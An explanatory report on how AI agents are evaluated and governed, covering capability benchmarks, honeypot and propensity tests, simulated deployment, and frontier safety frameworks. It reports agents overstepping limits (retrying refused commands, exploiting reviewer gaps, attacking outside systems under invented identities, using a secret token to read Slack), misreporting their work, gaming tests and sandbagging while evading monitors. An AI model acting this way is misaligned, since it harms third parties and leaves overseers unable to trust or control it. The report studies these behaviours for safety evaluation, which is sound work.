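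The bigger dispute is over the messy work that the tasks leave out. Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check. METR rates tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives an average of 3.2, with no task above 8. Work inside AI companies is messier. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

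*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task lengths that models can handle with 80% success. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted scores from another index to get the METR-style estimates, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the conversion alone can't explain such a large gap.

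A gap this large is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon do all of a researcher's job, but it is less reassuring about hacking. Someone trying to break into a computer gets clear feedback on whether it worked, much as an agent does in METR's tests, so the clean tasks may be a better guide to the hacking threat than to research.

METR has started to test judgement directly. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. The staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly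 below" it.

Uplift studies can also measure how well people do AI research with a model's help, including the judgement they contribute themselves. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two models with each other rather than with using no AI. That comparison suits a developer that already understands the older model and wants to know how much difference the new one makes.

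### Saturation and contamination

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. It can no longer show how much better one model is than another, or how far beyond the test either could go. METR had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which failed so few tasks that the upper end of METR's estimate reached 66 hours. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

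Saturation also makes cheap screening tests useless for ruling out dangerous abilities. Once every new model passes them, developers have to gather evidence about each model in slower and more expensive ways.

Tests are least precise at the top of the range of difficulty, where the most dangerous models are. Harder tasks would help, but they take a long time to make and calibrate. To measure how long people need for a 27-hour task, several professionals would each have to spend more than three working days on it, and some would fail. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the other 26.

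Contamination means a model has already seen a test's answers, usually because someone published them online and they ended up in its training data. An agent with internet access may also find them during the test. Either way, the score partly measures memory or search, and the model may do much worse on a new problem of the same kind.

Evaluators usually protect their tests by keeping the tasks private. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and when it tests open-weight models, it uses only hosting companies that agree not to retain the data. But outside researchers can't inspect a private task to see whether it is broken or too easy.

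Contamination, where a model has seen test answers during training, can inflate scores on dangerous-capability evaluations. Inflated scores lead to more caution, but only while people believe them. After several false alarms, a developer may start to dismiss high scores as memorised answers, including one that reflects a real ability. The better response is to write new versions of the same tasks and check whether the model still scores high.

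## How an agent's conduct is tested

Capability scores don't measure whether an agent will stay within its instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is far better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance, and it is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. But when OpenAI gave both models a chance to attack computers outside their assigned task, Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra would therefore get closer oversight if the models were ranked by ability, but Sol would if they were ranked by this test.

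Propensity evaluations are designed to identify agents that exceed what they are permitted to do. Testers give an agent a goal and an obstacle, and leave open a forbidden way around it. They also leave an acceptable way to end the task, even if that only means stopping and telling the user. The forbidden route has to be useful to the agent, because otherwise even a reckless agent would have no reason to take it and would pass the test.

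### A forbidden shortcut

The 56% figure comes from a "honeypot" test, or one with bait in it. OpenAI built it after agents taking a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In an ordinary ExploitGym problem, the agent must break into a particular target and retrieve a "flag", a secret string that proves it got in. For the honeypot test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in a nearby service that the agent had no permission to attack. One such service was a software registry with a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator. Breaking in took about as much work as one of the easier ExploitGym problems, so an agent was unlikely to do it by accident.

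OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Sol's rate as 55.4% when the model was set to reason for as long as possible. Astra left the bait alone and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test, so the figure seems to depend on the setup. In all these runs, the production safeguards were either absent or monitored the models without intervening. The results therefore describe how the models behave when nothing stops them, which differs from what a customer would see.

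OpenAI did not train Astra on honeypots like these, although its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. That makes the zero result more impressive, since Astra seems to have generalised from that training to an unfamiliar situation. But the test used only two planted services and one kind of task. Even if an agent never misbehaves in n independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, that upper limit is 1%, and an agent with a 1% rate and 1,000 such opportunities a day would misbehave about ten times a day.

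### Refused permissions and warnings

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has to work inside a restricted space on the computer. When it asks to run certain commands outside that space, a second model reviews the request and can block it. This arrangement is called Auto-review, and each refusal includes an instruction not to try anything similar.

One of OpenAI's tests begins just after a reviewer has refused an agent's command. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a gap in the reviewer's settings. Sol failed in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying, and exploited a gap in 0.3% of runs. Astra never failed. OpenAI wrote the test after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have learned the answers during training.

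Another test uses vaguer obstacles, such as an "access denied" error from a website or a notice about a content policy. Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and the test ran without the outside controls that might have stopped the agent. Still, the gap between the two tests suggests that both models obey a clear refusal much more reliably than an implied one. The failed login that the PocketOS agent worked around was also an implied refusal.

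### Simulated workplaces

OpenAI also tested its models in simulated offices with email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous, some files and accounts were easy to confuse, and the permissions were complicated, but every task had a safe way to finish. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions that tell the agent when to stop and ask the user, for example before making a purchase. Customers get the policy by default.

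| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths but did not reduce Astra's data leaks. A company that builds its own agent on Sol and leaves the policy out would therefore get an agent that behaves much worse than the one OpenAI ships.

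Some tests check whether an agent reports its work truthfully. In the simplest, testers give the model a broken search tool and a question that needs a web search, then check whether the model discloses the failure in its final answer. Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI also chose coding tasks that tend to elicit false reports, such as claims to have run checks that never happened. Sol made false reports on these tasks at four times Astra's rate. False reports matter for oversight because many users see only the agent's summary of what it did.

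### Replays of real incidents

Testers can also recreate a situation in which a real agent misbehaved and put a new model in it. AISI did this with Astra after models had attacked real open-source projects. In AISI's version, the model faces a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by mistake. Other language models simulate the internet, so the agent's actions don't affect anyone outside the test.

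OpenAI published AISI's findings in the system card. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code for software projects, invented identities to deceive their developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

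The same model never tried to attack OpenAI's honeypots, although both tests involve a hard hacking problem and a target outside the agent's remit. In AISI's test, it failed once in every eight or nine runs. AISI could not tell how far Astra's frequent suspicion that the setting was simulated affected its behaviour. Even so, a developer that had run only the honeypot test would have had no warning of these attacks.

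### Simulated deployment

All these tests use situations that someone invented or chose because they are difficult. They can show that a model sometimes misbehaves, but they reveal little about how often it will do so in ordinary use. In June 2026 OpenAI announced a method for estimating that frequency. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming.

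OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method tests an unreleased model on conversations that people had with an earlier one. OpenAI removes identifying details, keeps each conversation up to the user's last message, and has the new model write the next reply. For example, if a user asked ChatGPT to look up some prices and add them together, the new model responds to the same request. OpenAI does this for a large random sample of conversations. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the known kinds. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave, and can check that forecast against real use after release.

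Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about tools. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the actual rates of misbehaviour, though they had updated the method after the model's release.

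When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. On the types of disallowed content that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while the older tests were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The older tests use real prompts that previous models had handled badly, and a new model can improve on those prompts while getting worse at something else.

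The method did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that rates of misbehaviour would not change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than the baseline on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate overall. It had a clearer advantage where rates had changed substantially, and was more accurate on 8 of the 11 kinds in that group. This makes it more useful for spotting a sudden deterioration than for estimating a stable rate.

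The audit also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. The audit would have caught the same behavior in GPT-5.1 before that model's public release.

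Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on the state of files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to some services. A judge model then compared real and simulated continuations side by side; a perfect imitation would be mistaken for the real one 50% of the time. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all these aids, compared with 11.6% without them.

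OpenAI tested Astra with this version before release by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor checked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's. In one of Astra's, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged less often than Sol overall, but more often for searching for credentials.

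The monitor raised 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one per 1,600, so a company that gave Astra a million similar tasks could expect more than 600 flags. The comparison with Sol is slightly uncertain because the monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, which could account for some of the fall in flags.

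This method can't reliably detect very rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and then correcting for the bias, but old conversations can't reveal dangers that arise only from something new, such as a tool no earlier model had.

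### Comparing models from different developers

OpenAI's figures compare its own models with one another, while the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, compares models from several developers on the same private tasks. Its test of reward hacking covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 ordinary work scenarios. Gray Swan has also tested Astra in collaboration with OpenAI.

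| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |

All four reports date from November 2026. The two OpenAI models' cheating rates are too close to say confidently which model cheats more, but Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated about 23 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. A difference this large is useful to a company choosing which agents' work to check, although cheating on ordinary tasks is less serious than attacking a stranger's computer, and an agent that does one may not do the other.

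### When a result becomes a trigger

A conduct test becomes a trigger when a developer decides in advance what will happen if an agent fails it. For example, OpenAI now requires Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use them as coding agents, and then restricts their use for a period before allowing wider access.

The clearest public case is OpenAI's decision on 28 September 2026 to abandon the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but that its conduct was worse. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi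 Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not reliable enough to release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company's confirmation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI turned to later models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability, then released it after strengthening the safeguards. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's conduct. This makes some sense, because a developer can limit who may use a dangerous skill, whereas an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a problem for every customer.

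Jain's explanation compared the model with its predecessor. Such comparisons are fairly robust because any oddity in the test affects both models, but the standard is low if the predecessor behaved badly. Compared with Sol's 55.4%, a model that attacked the honeypot in 40% of runs would count as an improvement. A fixed limit avoids this problem, but enforcing it requires enough runs.

A failed test can show which control an agent needs, and it doesn't have to block a release. If an agent retries refused actions, its operator can end the session at the first refusal. If it misreports its work, the operator needs a log of what its tools did, because the agent's own summary is unreliable.

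### Which kind of test should count for more

Those who would put capability first argue that conduct changes too easily with the setting. Astra's results support this. It made no attacks on one hacking test, attacked in 12% of runs on another, and almost never attacked once the instructions were clearer. Good conduct also offers limited protection against misuse, because an agent that faithfully follows instructions may follow a criminal's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* accordingly ties its safeguards to levels of capability. By the same logic, Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb is to assume the worst about a capable model's aims and users.

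Some critics doubt that Astra's good results reflect good behaviour. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the model did worryingly well in most tests of its ability to look aligned while acting otherwise. The news site Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra deliberately underperforms on safety tasks it doesn't like.

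The case for testing conduct is that capability no longer separates the leading models. OpenAI released its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability in February 2026 and one at "Critical" seven months later. Once every leading model has passed a capability threshold, an overseer can't use it to decide which to examine first, but Gray Swan's results show that conduct still varies widely.

Supporters of conduct tests can answer the objection about settings by proposing tests in more settings, including simulations of real use. They can add that deception can distort capability scores too. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it.

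Defenders of capability thresholds reasonably argue that a threshold is useful even if every leading model crosses it, because any model that could help cause a disaster needs a minimum of protection. Simulated deployment cannot replace the threshold, since the worst harms are too rare to appear in the sample.

This last point seems decisive for the minimum level of oversight. Passing a conduct test is only weak evidence that an agent will behave well, because it may act differently in another setting. A failure is strong evidence of risk, since the agent has already overstepped. Developers should therefore set the minimum by capability and use conduct results mainly to add oversight. Conduct tests matter more for agents below the capability thresholds. For example, a modest coding agent with access to a company's cloud storage will never reach a threshold for catastrophic hacking, so its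 behavior when a login fails may be the owner's only warning that it will overstep.

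## From a test result to a risk rating

After a model is tested, people still have to decide how closely to watch it. Suppose the developer that worried about hospital networks finds that its new model reached the best-protected computer in seven of ten practice networks. Someone has to judge whether that makes the model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and if it does, someone senior has to accept the cost and delay. The leading developers make these decisions under their safety frameworks.

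### From scores to sign-off

OpenAI sets a warning score in advance for each automated evaluation, which its Preparedness Framework calls an "indicative threshold". In the hospital example, the developer might have chosen six networks out of ten. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for anyone to change it after seeing the result.

A score of seven out of ten is above the cutoff, but it may be misleading. If four of the ten networks shared a flaw, for example, a model that could exploit it could get into all four. At OpenAI, staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.

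Because the group weighs all the evidence, it can discount a misleading score. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether it discounted a score for being misleading or for being inconvenient.

A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers how the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against it, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. OpenAI has abandoned an earlier method of repeating the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, and now calls that method flawed. Refusals in such tests would hide the model's full skill.

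OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. Company leaders appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so the executives who answer for a delayed product choose the people who review its risks. Under the framework, only the board can overrule those executives.

### Three frameworks compared

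OpenAI simplified its scale to two levels of capability in April 2025, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The levels apply to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

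Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it, according to METR's December 2025 comparison of company policies. DeepMind also has levels for harmful manipulation and for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework and treats a model's ability to undermine safeguards as a subject for research, without a High or Critical level.

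Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy much more often. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, as current. It was the third version to take effect in ten weeks. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each version showing the changes. It also publishes reports that make a case for how much harm to expect from its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, records new thresholds for automated AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons.

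All three companies have set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so the wording can be compared directly.

| Developer and level | Who gets help | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" |
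| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 (version 3.0) | "low to medium resourced actors" | Gives "uplift in reference scenarios" that leads to additional "expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (version 2.2, since replaced) | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Can "significantly help" them "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons" |

The same model could get different ratings under these definitions. Suppose a model helps a biology graduate grow a known pathogen but not spread it. The model would meet OpenAI's definition, which requires only that the person can create the threat. It would not meet Anthropic's older definition, which also required help with deploying the weapon. Its rating under DeepMind's definition would depend on how much harm to expect from someone who has a pathogen but no good way to spread it.

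None of the companies puts a number on "meaningful", "significantly" or "severe scale" in these definitions. In the laboratory trial with novices, models made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is meaningful. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. METR quotes Microsoft as defending qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the science is young. The policies of xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which are easier for an outsider to check but stop being useful once models score near the maximum.

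OpenAI attaches numbers to one Critical threshold, the one for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. At four weeks per generation, three new generations could appear in the first three months, before anyone had confirmed that the threshold was crossed. OpenAI therefore pairs it with a leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which should come earlier but is harder to define.

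### OpenAI's unfinished revision

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company wanted a broader approach that would combine its safeguards for training and deployment.

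OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December, so version 2, from April 2025, still seems to be in force. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, its announcement linked to version 2. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a separate account of its safeguards from training to release.

The delay matters because version 2 does not say which safeguards a Critical model needs. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified them. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI has described its Critical safeguards in announcements about Astra, but outsiders can't compare its response with a standard that it set beforehand.

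### Shown, or not ruled out

Evidence about a dangerous capability is often inconclusive, so developers need a rule for when to add safeguards. They can add them once tests show that a model has the capability, or as soon as tests fail to rule it out.

The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions under these two rules. The laboratory trial, for example, was consistent with the models either giving novices no benefit or doubling their chances. A developer that waits for proof would do nothing, while one that wants to rule out a doubling would add safeguards.

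OpenAI began tightening its controls for Astra before it had confirmed that the model's capability was Critical. It announced the change on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), saying that it could not rule out Critical capability, and confirmed the rating 25 days later. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law, OpenAI mentions that it has treated models this way before "out of an abundance of caution". But it gives this only as an example of past practice and doesn't commit to doing the same next time.

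A developer that underestimates a model may fail to monitor it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

The two rules also give developers different incentives to test well. If safeguards are required only after tests prove a model dangerous, a developer with weak tests will find little and can release its model with few restrictions. A developer that must keep safeguards in place until tests rule out the danger has a reason to improve its tests, because weak ones leave it with expensive precautions.

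The second rule may force a developer to give every new model the top rating once the screening tests are saturated, and the precautions are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

Which of the two rules is right for a danger depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm it could do and how burdensome the precautions are. A simple calculation can combine all three.

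### How far a test result should move the estimate

The calculation starts with the prior, which is the probability, before testing, that a model is dangerous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so the prior is 10%. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the safe ones.

The test flags 80 of the 100 dangerous models and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 safe ones. Of these 170 positive results, 80 are correct, so a model that tests positive has a 47% chance of being dangerous. The other 830 models test negative, and 20 of those, or about 2.4%, are dangerous.

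In symbols, if p is the prior, s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches and f is the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, then

P(dangerous | positive) = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

More than half of the flagged models are safe, even though the test is fairly good, because there were nine times as many safe models as dangerous ones to begin with. A positive result therefore doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it raises the probability of danger nearly fivefold, which is too much for a developer to ignore.

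The prior matters as much as the test. If only 1% of models are dangerous, a positive result raises the probability that a model is dangerous to about 7.5%. If 30% are, a positive result raises it to about 77%, and even a negative result leaves it at nearly 9%. Developers rarely have a track record of dangerous models to calculate a prior from, so they have to use judgement, and two honest reviewers can rate the same score differently.

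A second test can help a great deal. In the example, a model that passes two such tests has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and one that fails both has about an 88% chance. But these figures hold only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. Running the same test again with the same weak scaffold would probably miss the same dangerous models.

### When oversight is worth its cost

Once a developer has an estimate of p, it can add oversight when

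p × L × r > c

where p is the probability that the agent is dangerous, L is the loss to expect if it is, r is the share of that loss that the oversight would prevent, and c is what the oversight costs over the same period.

Suppose a year of closer monitoring costs $450,000 and would prevent 60% of the loss from a dangerous agent. This table applies the rule to the probabilities in the last example, for possible losses of $5 million and $50 million.

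| Test result | p | Expected saving if L is $5 million | Expected saving if L is $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 10% | $300,000 | $3 million |
| Positive | 47% | $1.4 million | $14.1 million |
| Negative | 2.4% | $72,000 | $720,000 |

With $5 million at stake, the monitoring is worth buying only after a positive result, so the developer should be willing to pay up to about $163,500 for the test. With $50 million at stake, the monitoring is worth buying whatever the result, so a single test of this quality would not change the decision.

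The rule also sets the burden of proof. Oversight is worth its cost once p exceeds c / (L × r), which is 15% for the smaller loss and 1.5% for the larger. For the larger loss, the developer should keep watching the agent until it has very nearly ruled out the danger, which two independent negative results would do. Even the threshold for the smaller loss is far below proof. Waiting until a danger is almost certain makes sense only when oversight costs nearly as much as the harm it would prevent.

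A developer that counts only its own costs and losses when applying the rule will buy too little oversight. It pays the full cost of oversight, c, but if an agent shuts down a hospital, the patients and the hospital bear most of the loss, L. Regulators can correct for this by requiring developers to count losses to everyone. The rule also depends heavily on r. A monitor that reports a deleted database an hour later has an r close to zero for that kind of harm, however dangerous the agent is.

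### Safety margins

A developer's models may pass a capability threshold between one round of tests and the next. An alert threshold is a lower score that gives warning in time. How much lower it must be depends on how fast ability is growing. If ability doubles every d months and the tests are m months apart, it can grow by a factor of 2^(m/d) before anyone measures it again. So

alert threshold = danger level / 2^(m/d)

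Suppose a developer decides that a model with a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the developer tests every six months, its models' time horizons can grow by a factor of about 3.2 between tests, so the alert threshold has to be about 12.6 hours. If its best model scores 12 hours, the developer can expect about 38 hours at the next test, just under the danger level. If the model scores 20 hours and the developer does nothing, the developer can expect about 63 hours.

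| Months between tests | Growth between tests | Alert threshold for a 40-hour danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 3 | 1.8 times | 22 hours |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 12.6 hours |
| 12 | 10 times | 4 hours |

If safeguards take three months to build, the developer needs nine months' warning, and the alert threshold falls to about 7 hours. If the measured time horizon might be half the true one, an error METR considers common, the threshold falls further, to about 3.5 hours. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, so they passed this threshold long ago. At the current pace, they would reach 40 hours in about two months.

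Underestimating the pace of progress can use up the whole safety margin. A developer that expected ability to double every eight months would set its alert threshold at about 24 hours. If ability actually doubled every 3.6 months, a model that scored 23 hours would set off no alert, but its successor could score 73 hours by the next test. Frequent testing is a good defence because ability grows less between tests.

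The formula describes a series of improving models, or one model during training. A finished model's abilities grow more slowly, mainly as people find better tools and prompts for it.

OpenAI applies "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk, but its Frontier Governance Framework does not give their size. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Starting then is sensible, but without a number, nobody outside the company can tell whether it started early enough.

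### How outsiders scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues, working at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. One criterion is whether the company has a senior executive in charge of risk. They published all 780 scores, each with the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

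Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
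| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The lowest combined score is for analysing and evaluating risks, the step that turns test results into ratings. Companies can copy a good board structure from a bank, but nobody has yet found a precise way to define how much AI risk is too much. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development.

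Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change publicly and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and it would have to stay more protective than the other developer. But if every company adopted the same clause, the least careful one could still lead the others to weaken their safeguards.

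The scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, which may differ from what it does, and they depend on the scorers' judgement. The benchmark is demanding because it comes from industries with decades of experience. Siméon Campos helped both to devise it and to apply it. Anthropic has revised its policy several times since it was scored. The low marks are best read as showing how little an outsider can hold the companies to, and they are poor evidence of which company's models are safest.

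### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

A company with a clear risk tolerance could set its thresholds in terms of risk instead of capability. For instance, it might refuse to release a model that raised the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by more than 1 in 10,000. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly specify how much harm is acceptable.

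Harm depends on more than capability. Suppose a developer offers the same hacking model to the public and, in a separate product, to 50 vetted hospital security staff. A capability threshold gives both products the same rating, though the public one is far riskier. Risk can also rise while capability stays the same, for example if a thief copies the model and removes its safeguards. Safety engineers in other fields already take such factors into account. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisations that follow established standards choose their criteria for acceptable risk before they assess anything.

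Critics reply that nobody can estimate these risks well enough. Suppose a developer expects 20 gangs a year to try to misuse its model. It thinks one in ten will get past the safeguards, one in 20 of those will succeed, and each success will cost $100 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. But if each of the four numbers could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about $120,000 to $810 million. Even if the errors are unrelated and partly cancel out, the plausible range still runs from about $1 million to $90 million. A developer facing a $30 million limit could easily choose assumptions that kept its estimate below the limit.

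Anthropic's August report illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed. It supports this with four narrower claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Each claim supports only a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are independent. For example, if each one halved the odds of such misalignment, all four would cut the odds to a sixteenth. But a model that hid its aims well might undermine several of the claims at once, and the four together would then be little stronger than one.

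Capability thresholds also involve this uncertainty. A developer that sets its threshold at 40 hours has already guessed how much harm a model at that level would do, but has left the guess out of its framework. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

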